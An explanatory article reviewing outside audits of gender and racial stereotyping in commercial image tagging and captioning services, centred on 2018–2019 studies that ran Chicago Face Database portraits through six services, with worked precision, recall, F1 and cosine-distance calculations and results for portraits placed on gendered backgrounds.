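# Measuring demographic stereotyping in commercial image tagging and captioning services

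## How image description services work and how they can be tested from outside

Image description services are commercial programs that describe the contents of a photograph in words. A tagging service returns a short list of tags, often with a confidence score for each, while a captioning service writes a sentence or a paragraph. Researchers have tested whether these services describe people of different genders and races consistently. In these tests, called audits, they send chosen images to a service they do not control and study the output. They are mostly concerned with representational harm, which is harm done by how a group is portrayed rather than by denying it jobs, loans or housing (discussed in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

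### Tags, captions and face analysis

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a tagging service called Rekognition. In an example from AWS's *detect_labels* documentation, a picture of a lighthouse by the sea yields "lighthouse" (98.5% confidence), "rock" (79.2%) and "sea" (75.1%). Customers can set a minimum confidence, and by default the service drops labels below 55%. It also returns each label's parent categories, so a car is also tagged "vehicle" and "transportation". Google Cloud gives each label two scores, one for confidence and one for "topicality", or how much the label matters to the picture as a whole. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* that Google's service reported the same value for both. A tag's place in the list therefore probably reflects confidence more than importance.

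Photographs of people give less tidy results. For *Social B(eye)as*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) ran portraits from the Chicago Face Database through six services in October 2018 and collected the tags. Psychologists built the database for research on topics such as stereotyping and prejudice. Everyone in it wears the same grey T-shirt in front of the same white background and looks straight at the camera. The table sorts some of the tags the services returned for one portrait, of an Asian woman with a neutral expression.

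| Service | Tags returned | Words for gender | Looks, character or occupation | Wrong on the face of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 10 | none | beauty | none |
| Amazon Rekognition | 8 | female, woman | none | none |
| IBM Watson | 5 | none | anchorperson, official | none |
| Clarifai | 20 | girl, woman | friendly, funny, cute, pretty | none |
| Microsoft Computer Vision | 18 | man, woman | none | donut, man, smiling |
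| Imagga | 16 | none | sexy, attractive, pretty, model | smile |

Most of the remaining tags named parts of the face, colors or the photograph itself. Google's list was nearly all anatomy. Watson produced only five tags, two of them occupations that nothing in the picture supports. Imagga's list also included "mug shot".

Captioning services describe an image in a phrase or sentence. Microsoft's *Image captions (version 4.0)* documentation gives the example "a man pointing at a screen", with a confidence of 0.489. Microsoft's captions use "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, but customers can switch to "person". Taggers draw on a fixed vocabulary and rarely link an adjective or verb to a particular person. Microsoft's tags for the portrait, for example, included "holding" without indicating who was holding what. A caption can use any word and has to attach its verbs to someone. Wang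 and colleagues describe the usual captioning system of the time as two models in sequence. A vision model extracts features and labels from the image, then a language model writes the sentence one word at a time, with each word depending on those before it. Either model can introduce errors. The vision model might detect a soccer ball only when a man is beside it, or the language model might begin with "A woman" and continue with whatever usually follows those words. Most captioning now uses vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, often at paragraph length.

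Face analysis is a separate product from tagging. AWS describes it as finding a face and reporting characteristics such as a smile, glasses, a mustache or gender. The gender prediction is either male or female, and AWS warns customers not to use it to determine anyone's gender identity, since a male actor in a long wig and earrings might be classified as female. Rekognition's tagging function does not return these facial details. Tagging services have no dedicated gender field, but they still return gendered tags, both directly ("woman") and by association ("pretty", "handsome"), as Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) point out in *To “See” is to Stereotype*. This makes them harder to audit than face analysis, because they can also leave gender out.

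### Who uses the descriptions

The obvious use of these services is photo search. AWS (2021) suggested that a social media platform could let people search for every picture with a beach or a golden retriever in it, and that publishers could match advertisements to the contents of their videos. Online shops infer a customer's "personal style" from the items they look at. Barlas and colleagues report that the dating app Hinge similarly used Clarifai to work out which looks a user was drawn to and suggest matches. Social scientists are customers too. *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) describes one case in which researchers ran Instagram pictures through Imagga to learn about public health. Any skew in the tags then ends up in the research findings or the app, quite possibly without the buyer knowing.

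Blind and low-vision people have the most direct stake in image descriptions. Their screen readers read out alt text, a written description attached to an image, but most people who post pictures never write one. Facebook began generating alt text automatically in 2016. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook's system described a photograph of President Kennedy's motorcade moments before the assassination as "Ten people, car." Chat models have since made descriptions much more detailed. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who regularly used captioning tools such as Be My AI, Seeing AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Participants interviewed for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) liked that Be My AI described people's hair, age, gender and ethnicity, although three of them reported that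 it had got someone's gender wrong. Microsoft warns of the same error in its *Overview* of alt text generation, and of captions that call an adult woman "girl", and someone who cannot see the picture has few ways of catching such mistakes.

### Why outsiders audit, and two ways of doing it

Outsiders cannot look for bias by inspecting a service's model or the data behind it. In *Social B(eye)as*, Barlas and colleagues list three obstacles: providers guard their services as trade secrets, deep learning models are hard to explain in any case, and many of the developers who buy the services are not experts in machine learning. Providers usually keep even the full list of possible tags secret. AWS is an exception and published its complete list in July 2021; Microsoft advertises more than 10,000 concepts. But a list of tags does not show which photographs will trigger each one, so outsiders can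 only test a service by varying the images and recording the output.

Kyriakou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of audit. In a within-platform audit, researchers systematically vary the input to one service and observe how the output changes. Their example is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 test of Google's advertising system, in which searches for names common among Black children brought up more advertisements about arrests than searches for white-sounding names did. In a cross-platform audit, researchers send the same input to several services. One group compared hotel ratings on Booking.com with those on two other sites and found that Booking.com's were inflated.

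The hotel case shows why the within-platform design is not enough. If a site inflates all its hotels' ratings alike, comparing those hotels with each other will not reveal the inflation. Similarly, a tagging service that returned "donut" for every portrait would show no difference between men and women, and only a comparison with other services would reveal that its tags were odd. The cross-platform design can miss a mistake that all six companies share, and when the companies disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is right.

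### Three faults, and the lack of an answer key

A description can be wrong. Kyriakou and colleagues print the tags for three more women from the Chicago Face Database, one Asian, one Black and one white. All three were tagged "necktie" by Microsoft, though they were wearing the grey T-shirt, and "man" by Imagga.

A description can also be correct but selective. A service's tags may all be true but tend to mention men's occupations and women's looks, which implies that work is more notable in men and appearance in women. Katzman and colleagues count this pattern as stereotyping.

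A description can change when only the person changes, as when similarly composed photographs of a male and a female chief executive get different tags. Such a difference is not necessarily an error, since two descriptions of near-identical scenes might differ and both be accurate. A service can also make errors without showing any difference. If it called everyone a man, it would give the same answer for every photograph and be wrong about every woman.

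Auditors can find wrong descriptions by measuring error rates, selective ones by comparing how often each group receives each kind of tag, and ones that change with the person shown by altering the image. Katzman and colleagues list two further approaches: looking for tags that should never appear, such as slurs, and examining a model's internal representations, which requires access that auditors of commercial services lack. They also warn that no single approach is definitive, and that a measurement alone does not show which harm its authors had in mind.

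An auditor can measure error rates only where there is a right answer to compare against, and most tags don't have one. The people in the Chicago Face Database reported their own gender and race, so an auditor can check "man" and "woman", at least within the database's two gender categories. There is no such record for "friendly", or for whether a good description should mention freckles. Wang and colleagues call the choice of what is salient "inherently subjective" and give the example of a kitchen caption that mentions only the wooden cabinets and black appliances.

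Human descriptions do not provide an agreed standard either. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019), paid online workers in India and the United States each gave ten words or short phrases for portraits from the same database. Gender appeared in 68% of the Indian descriptions and 74% of the American ones, and race or ethnicity in 38% and 41%. About half the descriptions in each country included something abstract, such as a trait, an emotion or a judgment of looks. For the woman in the table above, Indian workers wrote "wheatish complexion" and "oval face", while Americans wrote "makeup free" and "grey sweatshirt". It is hard to call any of these incorrect. An auditor also could not simply use the workers' habits as the standard, because what workers chose to mention often varied with the person's gender and race.

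The best description also depends on its purpose. Hanley and colleagues review studies in which blind users wanted gender, race and physical appearance described on social networks, and others in which they generally preferred concrete visual details to identity categories. One Be My AI user suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman". Companies make these choices in advance. Facebook started with 200 common concepts and removed 103, including words for gender and vague adjectives like "young" and "happy". It then required roughly 80% confidence to show the remaining 97, and as much as 98% for a few sensitive ones. From a missing tag alone, an outside tester therefore can't tell whether the model failed to detect something, its confidence score fell below the threshold, or the company had excluded the word.

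### Fairness and confounds

Group fairness requires comparable error rates or treatment across groups, while individual fairness, also called consistency, requires similar outputs for similar inputs. A service can easily meet one requirement without the other. A service that returns "man" for every portrait is consistent, but its error rate is zero for men and 100% for women. A service that tags a random half of the men and a random half of the women as "friendly" treats the two groups equally but is inconsistent, since near-identical portraits would get different tags. Conditional demographic parity, a stricter version of the group comparison, compares groups only among images with the same relevant content.

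That restriction guards against confounds, which are differences between the groups, other than gender or race, that could explain the result. For example, if the women in a sample of ordinary photographs stand in kitchens more often than the men do, their tags will differ, and the kitchens may be the only reason.

Auditors have two main remedies. One is to use controlled images, such as the Chicago portraits, which are alike in pose, clothing, lighting and background. Hair, age and face shape still vary between sitters, so a difference in a service's output for two portraits proves very little, and auditors have to compare averages over many people. The other is to make a counterfactual pair, two versions of one image that differ only in the person's apparent gender or race. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this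 by editing only the face in real photographs. The paper acknowledges that an edit can alter more of the face than intended, or change parts of the image outside it.

Controlled test images are less realistic than the photographs people usually upload. Few dating app photos, for example, show someone in a grey T-shirt against a white wall. A disparity found on edited faces is much better evidence about the cause than one found in everyday photographs, but it can't be used to estimate how often users encounter the same disparity in them.

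### Precision, recall, F1 and cosine distance

For tags with a checkable answer, auditors borrow standard accuracy measures. Take "woman". Precision is the share of portraits tagged "woman" that do show women. Recall is the share of all portraits of women that get the tag. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a service receives portraits of ten women and ten men and tags five of them "woman", four correctly. Precision for that tag is 4/5, or 0.8, and recall is 4/10, or 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53. This is slightly below their ordinary average of 0.6 because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure. The score is the same whether the service called the other six women men or used no gender word for them. Calling them men would lower the precision of "man", however, so it is useful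 to calculate the scores for men and women separately and read them together.

Cosine distance compares whole descriptions, and it needs no right answer. Researchers first sort the tags into themes, for example demographic ("woman", "young"), concrete ("hair", "shirt") and abstract ("friendly", "pretty"). Each description then becomes a list of proportions, one per theme. For two such lists a and b:

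cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the matching proportions, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. Suppose one description is 20% demographic, 60% concrete and 20% abstract, and another is 20%, 20% and 60%. The top of the fraction is 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.28. Each list has length √0.44, so the bottom is 0.44. The fraction is therefore 0.64, and the distance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A distance of 0 means the descriptions have the same proportions, however many tags each has, and a distance of 1 means they have no theme in common.

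The measure suits both audit designs. Kyriakou and colleagues used it to compare different services' descriptions of the same portrait. In their 2020 study, Barlas and colleagues used it to compare one service's descriptions of the same person in different settings. But the measure detects only differences in theme, so replacing "cute" with "sexy" leaves the distance at 0 because both words count as judgments of appearance.

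## Six tagging services given the same 597 portraits

In October 2018, Barlas and colleagues collected tags for the same 597 studio portraits from all six services. Kyriakou and colleagues used these tags to check whether each service treated men and women of four racial groups alike, and how far the services agreed. Several other studies used the same portraits, so a good part of the evidence on tagging services from that period depends on a single set of faces.

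### The portraits

Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink (2015), in *The Chicago face database*, describe how they took the first 158 portraits. They recruited volunteers aged 18 to 40, some amateur actors, and paid each $20 for a session of about 20 minutes. Each volunteer put on the grey T-shirt and sat at a fixed distance from a camera at eye level, with three lamps in front and above. The team then used Photoshop to remove earrings, piercings and facial hair, scale the faces to a similar size, even out the color temperature and insert the white background. Everyone in this first batch identified as Black or white, and the team added Asian and Latino people later.

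All 597 portraits in the audit have neutral expressions, and they show 307 women and 290 men. Of the sitters, 197 are Black, 183 white, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. Sitters chose their gender from two options and their race from four. The database also includes ratings from at least 30 people per face, who scored attractiveness, trustworthiness and other qualities from 1 to 7, comparing the sitter only with people of the same race and gender.

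The six services came from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and two smaller firms that specialize in computer vision, Clarifai and Imagga. The researchers used each company's general, ready-made model, the one a developer with no knowledge of machine learning would probably use.

### Sixteen themes

The six services have different vocabularies, so counting individual words would not get a comparison very far. Three researchers therefore grouped the tags by meaning, each working alone, and then met until they agreed on 16 themes:

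- **Demographic:** masculine words, feminine words, age, race.
- **Concrete:** actions, body, hair, clothing, colors, size and shape, and the photograph itself ("portrait", "indoors").
- **Abstract:** judgments (mostly of looks), character traits, emotions, occupations.
- **Other:** tags with no obvious connection to the picture, such as "doughnut" and "temple".

A tag could belong to more than one theme. "Girl", for example, counts as both a feminine word and an age word.

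Amazon used only 32 different tags across all the portraits, and Clarifai used 95. Clarifai's list included 38 abstract tags, while Amazon and Microsoft had none. The only word about race in the six vocabularies was Clarifai's "multicultural", so any racial difference in the results had to appear in the use of other words.

By cosine distance, Amazon and Google were the most alike (0.05 on average) and Google and Microsoft the least (0.69). The 0.05 slightly overstates how similar Amazon and Google are. Amazon mostly returned general words such as "person", "human" and "face", while Google listed features such as eyebrows and chins, but both kinds of word count toward the body theme, which outweighs the other themes. A description with six body words and two feminine ones is only 0.05 away from a description made up entirely of body words. The two services behaved very differently on gender.

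### Who gets called a man

To score gender, Kyriakou and colleagues compared the number of masculine and feminine tags in each description. They classified the description as "man" if it had more masculine tags, "woman" if it had more feminine tags, and no guess if it had equal numbers of each or no gendered tags.

| Service | No guess | Men: precision | Men: recall | Men: F1 | Women: precision | Women: recall | Women: F1 |
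|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 201 | 1.00 | .23 | .37 | .81 | .87 | .84 |
| Clarifai | 110 | .81 | 1.00 | .89 | 1.00 | .41 | .59 |
| Google | 439 | .99 | .50 | .67 | 1.00 | .03 | .06 |
| Imagga | 131 | .61 | .98 | .75 | 1.00 | .003 | .01 |
| Microsoft | 150 | .66 | .98 | .79 | 1.00 | .04 | .08 |
| Watson | 329 | .86 | .41 | .56 | .98 | .40 | .57 |

Under the rule, for example, Amazon's tags implied that 67 sitters were men. All 67 were, so precision for men is 67/67, or 1.00. The set contains 290 men, so recall is 67/290, or about 0.231. F1 is then 2 × 1.00 × 0.231 / (1.00 + 0.231), or about 0.375, which the authors report as .37. Amazon's tags implied that about 62 of the other 223 men were women and did not imply a gender for the rest.

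The other five services leaned the opposite way, though Watson did so only slightly. Imagga leaned furthest. Its tags implied a gender for 466 portraits, and that gender was male for 465 of them, including about 181 of the 307 women. Imagga used only one feminine word, on one portrait.

It is hard to tell from outside the company why this happened. Matsangidou and Otterbacher, in *What is Beautiful Continues to be Good*, ran the portraits through four of the services in July and August 2018 and got the same split of 465 to 1 from Imagga. They had followed the company's advice to keep only tags with a confidence above 0.30, so Imagga may have produced words like "woman" with scores too low to be kept.

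F1 scores can make this sort of behavior look better than it is. A program that printed "man" for every portrait would have a precision of 290/597 (0.49) and a recall of 1.00, for an F1 of about 0.65 on men. Imagga's 0.75 and Microsoft's 0.79 are not far above that. Google had a similar score, 0.67, for a different reason. It rarely used a gendered word and almost never used a wrong one. Clarifai had the best pair of scores overall, but it was right about all 290 men and only 128 of the women.

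The "no guess" column also combines portraits that received no gendered words with portraits that received conflicting ones. Matsangidou and Otterbacher counted these separately and found that Microsoft gave 178 portraits both masculine and feminine words. Clarifai did this for 117 portraits and left none without a gendered word, so its "no guesses" were presumably nearly all ties.

The scoring rule also affects whether a service appears to treat races differently. Kyriakou and colleagues used logistic regression to compare the odds that a service would get a sitter's gender right across races. The odds for Black sitters were 0.42 times those for Asian sitters at Clarifai and 0.57 times at Watson. Clarifai correctly identified the gender of 78% of Asian sitters and 60% of Black sitters. Microsoft showed no racial difference in this analysis, but Matsangidou and Otterbacher, who counted contradictory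 descriptions as errors, found that it correctly identified the gender of 10% of Black sitters and 31% of white sitters.

Both teams also counted a missing gender as a mistake. This makes sense for customers who want gender in the tags, but much less for those who would rather leave it out. According to the 2019 audit, the gap for Black sitters may come from training data with too many light-skinned faces. This is plausible, but nothing in the audit tests it.

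### Looks and character

Three services tagged people's looks. Imagga did so for 98% of the portraits and Clarifai for 72%. Google had only one such tag, "beauty", which it applied to 32 people, all women.

For Imagga and Clarifai, the researchers compared the share of each description made up of judgment tags. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would produce, and reported η² (eta squared), the fraction of total variation a factor accounts for. Clarifai also used character traits often enough for the researchers to analyze them the same way.

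| Outcome | η² for gender | η² for race | Which groups got more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, judgments | .44 | .07 | Women; Asian, Latino and white people more than Black people |
| Imagga, judgments | .13 | .04 | Women; Asian people more than all others |
| Clarifai, traits | .30 | .06 | Men; Black, Latino and white people more than Asian people |

An η² of .44 is very large. It means that a sitter's gender alone accounts for almost half the variation in how much Clarifai's tags described their looks. The race effects are real but much smaller.

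By contrast, men received more trait tags than women. Clarifai's traits included "friendly", "confidence", "strength" and "intelligence". It applied "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men. If gender had made no difference, about 27 of the 55 would have been men.

These two findings are partly linked. Clarifai returned exactly 20 tags for every portrait, so each extra tag about a woman's looks took a place that a trait might have filled. But this limit cannot explain the result for "intelligence", because Clarifai could have left out many other tags instead.

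Kyriakou and colleagues also write that Clarifai used "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women. This is slightly too strong, because a later paper by the same group lists "cute" among Clarifai's tags for a white man.

The database's ratings can't show whether the Black sitters were less attractive, as a group, than the others, because the raters compared each face only with others of the same race and gender. Given that limit, the averages are only weak evidence, but Black men had the highest of the four groups of men (3.17 out of 7), and Black women had the lowest of the four groups of women (3.33).

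Matsangidou and Otterbacher found that the tags partly matched human judgments of attractiveness. Clarifai's and Imagga's use of words for looks correlated with the raters' attractiveness scores at 0.25 and 0.32. Clarifai's use of these words correlated more strongly with the brightness of the face in the photograph, at 0.49 for men and 0.40 for women. They interpret brightness as a sign of youth. Skin color seems a more obvious explanation, and they did not control for race, so this correlation may just reflect the racial gap in Clarifai's tags.

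They also tested for the "what is beautiful is good" stereotype, the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. They split the sitters at the median attractiveness score and counted positive words. All four services used more of them for the more attractive half, but attractiveness accounted for less than 1% of the variation for each service.

Even this small effect is doubtful, because words about appearance can also count as positive. Microsoft's average for positive words is identical to its average for "attractiveness" words, a category that included "smile" and "smiling". The study seems to have counted the same word, probably "smiling", in both categories.

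### Emotions and occupations

For emotion and occupation tags, Kyriakou and colleagues recorded only whether a description contained any, and ran logistic regressions with Asian women as the reference group. Their models have a separate term for every combination of race and gender, so the coefficients reproduce the raw rates exactly. For Watson's occupation tags on Black men, the sum of the terms is −0.856 + 0.045 + 0.740 − 3.330 = −3.401. Raising e to that power gives odds of 0.033, or a rate of 3.2%, which is 3 men out of 93. The same arithmetic gives the other figures in the table below, each of which is the percentage of a group that received at least one such tag.

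| Group | Watson: occupation | Clarifai: occupation | Clarifai: emotion | Google: "emotion" | Imagga: "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 30 | 9 | 72 | 12 | 30 |
| Asian men | 31 | 4 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Black women | 47 | 14 | 67 | 25 | 33 |
| Black men | 3 | 14 | 85 | 23 | 0 |
| Latina women | 43 | 9 | 61 | 18 | 30 |
| Latino men | 42 | 0 | 90 | 4 | 0 |
| White women | 31 | 4 | 72 | 32 | 18 |
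| White men | 47 | 0 | 80 | 14 | 1 |

The Watson column is the most striking. Watson gave nearly half of the Black women and white men an occupation, usually a flattering one such as "scientist", "official", "orator" or "thinker", but it gave one to hardly any Black men. The paper mentions only that Black men got few compared with Asian women, which understates the disparity. A grey T-shirt doesn't indicate an occupation, so Watson's descriptions of Black men were, if anything, more accurate than the others. An error rate would therefore miss the problem, which is how differently Watson portrayed the groups.

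Clarifai gave an occupation tag ("athlete", "business", "military" or "model") to 14% of Black sitters and 4% of everyone else, but the authors found no link between these tags and race or gender. Their regression compared each group with the 57 Asian women, only five of whom had such a tag, so it was unlikely to detect the difference. The authors don't break the results down by tag, though the tags they print for one Black woman include "athlete".

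Something similar happened with Imagga's "happy" tag. The regression showed no significant difference, but the rates work out to 84 women and one man. When a group has no cases, the estimated coefficient goes toward minus infinity and its standard error becomes very large, so the usual significance test fails where the gap is widest.

Clarifai's emotion tags were "joy", "happiness", "enjoyment" and "satisfaction", and it gave them to men more often than to women in all four racial groups. Two services therefore attributed happiness to people with neutral faces, but one did so mainly for women and the other more often for men, so a single stereotype doesn't explain the results from all six services.

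### Comparison with human descriptions

Barlas and colleagues published the services' tags alongside tags from Indian and American online workers as the Social B(eye)as dataset, which lets readers check whether the services just repeat what people say about faces. Three workers in each country described every portrait. To fit the workers' words, the researchers had to expand the typology from 16 themes to 21, adding ones for nonbinary gender and for tags that note an absence, such as "beardless".

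The workers used far more words, around 1,600 different tags in each country. Between them they used 184 tags for race, ethnicity, nationality or religion, while the services used only one. They also produced seven tags that the researchers classed as unambiguously racist or sexist, and the services produced none. Companies may well have removed such words in advance.

But the workers gave opin ions of the person, such as "beautiful" or "normal", less often than Clarifai and Imagga did. Otterbacher and colleagues found them in 26% of Indian descriptions and 22% of American ones. The figures for Clarifai and Imagga were 72% and 98%. Clarifai gave 20 tags per portrait and the workers only ten, which explains some of the gap. Imagga averaged about 12, so the number of tags can't explain much of its figure. The workers also tended to put abstract words late in their lists, and only 3–5% of them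 began with one.

In *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) studied which kind of description people consider fair. They showed each of 320 Americans one of eight portraits with two lists of tags, one from Clarifai and one from American workers, without revealing which was which. Participants had to imagine that a dating site used the tags to search profiles. In a pilot study, only five of 80 people had preferred Clarifai's list. Others often passed it over because it called a woman "man" or "child", so the researchers removed all gender and age words before the main experiment.

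Even so, 67% judged the workers' tags fairer, while 31% chose Clarifai's. The exceptions were the two attractive white sitters, with only 48% preferring the workers' tags for the woman and 28% for the man.

Each portrait came with its own pair of lists. The workers' list for the white man included "angry", "messy hair" and "small lips", while Clarifai's included "friendly" and "fine-looking". Participants may have been reacting to those words rather than to his race or looks, so the result doesn't establish that people think algorithms are fair to good-looking white people. Accuracy was the most common reason people gave, appearing in 214 of the 320 explanations. Those who preferred Clarifai were much more likely to mention politeness or offense (30% against 7%).

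People disagreed about subjective tags too. Some thought them unfair in principle and others thought them appropriate for a dating site, so a company could not satisfy both groups with one list of tags.

### Is everyone tagged as a person?

Each of the 597 portraits shows one person, so each should get a tag such as "person" or "human". Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues checked this in *Person, Human, Neither*. Amazon used both words on every portrait, and Microsoft used "person" on every one. Watson missed one sitter, a Black woman. Imagga missed eight, all women, five of them Black. Clarifai missed ten and tagged another two, both Black, "no person". It also tagged those two "face" and, the published counts imply, "people", which contradicts "no person".

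Google gave no word for a human being to 492 of the 597 portraits. This is less serious than it sounds, because 482 of them were tagged "face" and Google's tags were mostly anatomical terms. The gap between the sexes is harder to dismiss, because 94% of women got no such word, compared with 70% of men.

Barlas and colleagues write that Black women had the highest error rates. That is true of Imagga, and Watson's only miss was on a portrait of a Black woman. It's not true of Google, which left out the word for 88% of Black women, 96% of white women, 98% of Asian women and all 56 Latina women. At Clarifai, white women had the most misses, five of the 12. Apart from Google's, these counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about any group.

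Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) ran an earlier check on ordinary photographs. Their tool, *FairTest*, searches a program's output for associations with race, gender and other attributes. They tried it on a freely available, non-commercial tagger, using 1,405 photographs of Black people and 1,243 of white people from the ImageNet collection. The tagger returned "person" for 96% of the Black people and 99% of the white people, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

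It also returned "cart", "drum" and "helmet" more often for Black people, which points to the test's weakness. If the two sets of photographs showed different activities and settings, people may have been harder to detect in one set. The Chicago portraits rule out that explanation, but they are much easier to tag.

### Emotion services

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold dedicated functions for reading emotion from a face. *Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services* (Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2020) tested all three on the neutral portraits in the Chicago Face Database and on its photographs of some of the same sitters with posed expressions of anger, fear and happiness. The researchers also asked online workers to label these images.

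They report that the services often attributed hostile emotions to Black people and may have been more likely than the workers to reproduce the "angry black man" stereotype. The research group's page, CYENS's *Prejudice Evolution in Computer Vision Algorithms*, says the study covered only Black and white people.

Individual results can easily point the other way. Among the neutral faces printed as examples, Amazon scored a white man 63 out of 100 for anger and a Black man 16. The services are also hard to compare. Microsoft gave probabilities for eight emotions, including "neutral". Google gave a rough likelihood for each of four emotions and had no neutral option, so it could mark a face as neutral only by rating all four unlikely.

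### Limits of the portraits

The database recorded each sitter as one of two genders and one of four races, so these studies don't show how the services describe nonbinary or mixed-race people. Its makers have since added 88 multiracial sitters. *The India Face Set* (Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2021) added another 142 people photographed in India, and acknowledged that the original sitters were all volunteers in the United States. Most of the original Asian sitters were American-born with East Asian ancestry, so results for "Asian women" here apply to a fairly narrow group.

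The tags date from 2018. Companies update their models without notice, and some have since withdrawn gendered tags altogether, so the figures are not a reliable basis for choosing a service today.

The portraits also have no setting. Barlas and colleagues later put the same sitters in front of different backgrounds to see what would change.

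## The same portraits placed on gendered backgrounds

Most photographs of people include a setting, and a tagging service may have learned to link some settings with one gender. To test this, Barlas and colleagues placed each of the 597 Chicago portraits in eight rooms and compared the tags in *To “See” is to Stereotype*. They drew on a theory that people form stereotypes by repeatedly seeing a group in a role, so that someone who often sees women in a role comes to think that women suit it. If the services had learned similar associations, they should recognize a woman more easily in a wedding dress shop than in a mechanic's garage.

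### Eight rooms without people

The researchers used labor statistics and earlier studies of occupational stereotypes to choose four settings associated with women and four associated with men. They got one photograph of each from free image libraries. The rooms had to be empty, so that any tags about a person would refer to the sitter. They also had to be recognizable with the middle covered, because the sitter would go there.

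Online workers in the United States then wrote down where they thought each photograph was taken and rated it from 0 (feminine) through 5 (neutral) to 10 (masculine). Each of the eight rooms got 50 responses, and the researchers discarded 26 of the 400 because the worker had the place completely wrong. Only the wedding dress shop, with a median rating of 0, and the garage, with a median of 9, were strongly gendered. The other six rooms had medians between 4 and 7. Workers rated both the kindergarten and the university classroom as exactly neutral, but the study still treats the kindergarten as feminine and the classroom as masculine.

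The team erased the white studio background in Photoshop, checked the results by eye, and ran a script that placed each sitter at the bottom center of each room, producing 597 × 8 = 4,776 images. The sitters kept their grey T-shirts and studio lighting, so they can look pasted in. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with the plain portraits than for comparisons between men and women in the same room, who should look about equally artificial. Hair might be an exception, because the Photoshop tool selects pixels by color and could have left more of a white fringe around some hairstyles than others, which would affect racial groups differently.

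The researchers collected tags for the composites in December 2019 from Amazon, Clarifai, Imagga, Microsoft and IBM Watson. They also collected Google's tags but dropped them after Google stopped returning gender tags in February 2020.

The tags for the plain portraits seem to be older than the composite tags. For all five services, their gender counts are identical to those Kyriakou and colleagues published from the October 2018 tags. A difference between a plain portrait and a composite could therefore come from the background or from an update to the service during the 14 months between the two sets of tags. Comparisons between rooms don't have this problem, because all the composite tags date from the same month.

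### Gendered words in each room

The scoring rule was the same as in the earlier audit. The table gives the number of sitters each service tagged as women and as men. The correct counts are always 307 women and 290 men.

| Background | Workers' rating | Amazon | Clarifai | Imagga | Microsoft | Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain portrait) | – | 329 / 67 | 128 / 359 | 1 / 465 | 13 / 434 | 127 / 141 |
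| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 9 / 46 | 370 / 115 | 1 / 238 | 75 / 109 | 0 / 0 |
| Baby nursery | 4 | 40 / 148 | 217 / 325 | 0 / 434 | 35 / 354 | 60 / 86 |
| Home kitchen | 4 | 18 / 73 | 191 / 334 | 0 / 182 | 99 / 194 | 0 / 0 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 0 / 21 | 164 / 412 | 0 / 160 | 50 / 459 | 4 / 0 |
| University classroom | 5 | 126 / 348 | 173 / 283 | 0 / 387 | 19 / 416 | 6 / 5 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 5 / 177 | 57 / 342 | 0 / 359 | 84 / 328 | 0 / 0 |
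| Sports bar | 7 | 31 / 43 | 250 / 307 | 0 / 184 | 71 / 402 | 0 / 0 |
| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 0 / 208 | 17 / 404 | 0 / 446 | 2 / 451 | 0 / 0 |

The most common effect of adding a background was the loss of gendered words. Watson assigned a gender to 268 plain portraits, but to none of the portraits in five of the eight rooms. The simplest explanation is that each service returns a limited number of tags, so tags for the room can displace tags for the person.

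A description that doesn't name a person's gender can still be gendered. For the plain portrait of one Latino man, Watson's tags included "stubble", "actor" and "young man". On the wedding dress shop background, all of these disappeared, and Watson described his clothes as a women's cape and a women's scarf. The scoring rule counts this as no guess about his gender.

Microsoft tagged more people as women in every room except the garage than on the plain portraits. The paper points out the increase in the four feminine rooms, but the second-highest count came from the professional kitchen. This looks like a general effect of adding a background.

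### Clarifai in the wedding dress shop

Clarifai's results come closest to what the researchers expected. It tagged 128 of the plain portraits as women, and 370 when the background was a wedding dress shop. Its F1 score rose from .59 to .88 for women and fell from .89 to .57 for men.

These figures are enough to work out who got which tag. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct / (tagged + actual)

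where "tagged" is the number of people given the label and "actual" is the number it truly applies to. For women in the wedding dress shop, the number of correct tags is therefore .88 × (370 + 307) / 2, or about 298. The other 72 people tagged as women were men. The same calculation for men gives .57 × (115 + 290) / 2, or about 115, so everyone Clarifai tagged as a man there was one. The table below applies this arithmetic to three of the rooms. Because the published scores are rounded, the numbers may be off by one or two.

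| | Plain portrait | Wedding dress shop | Garage | Sports bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women tagged as women | 128 | 298 | 17 | 245 |
| Women tagged as men | 69 | 0 | 116 | 35 |
| Women, no guess | 110 | 9 | 174 | 27 |
| Men tagged as men | 290 | 115 | 288 | 272 |
| Men tagged as women | 0 | 72 | 0 | 5 |
| Men, no guess | 0 | 103 | 2 | 13 |
| F1 for women | .59 | .88 | .10 | .88 |
| F1 for men | .89 | .57 | .83 | .91 |

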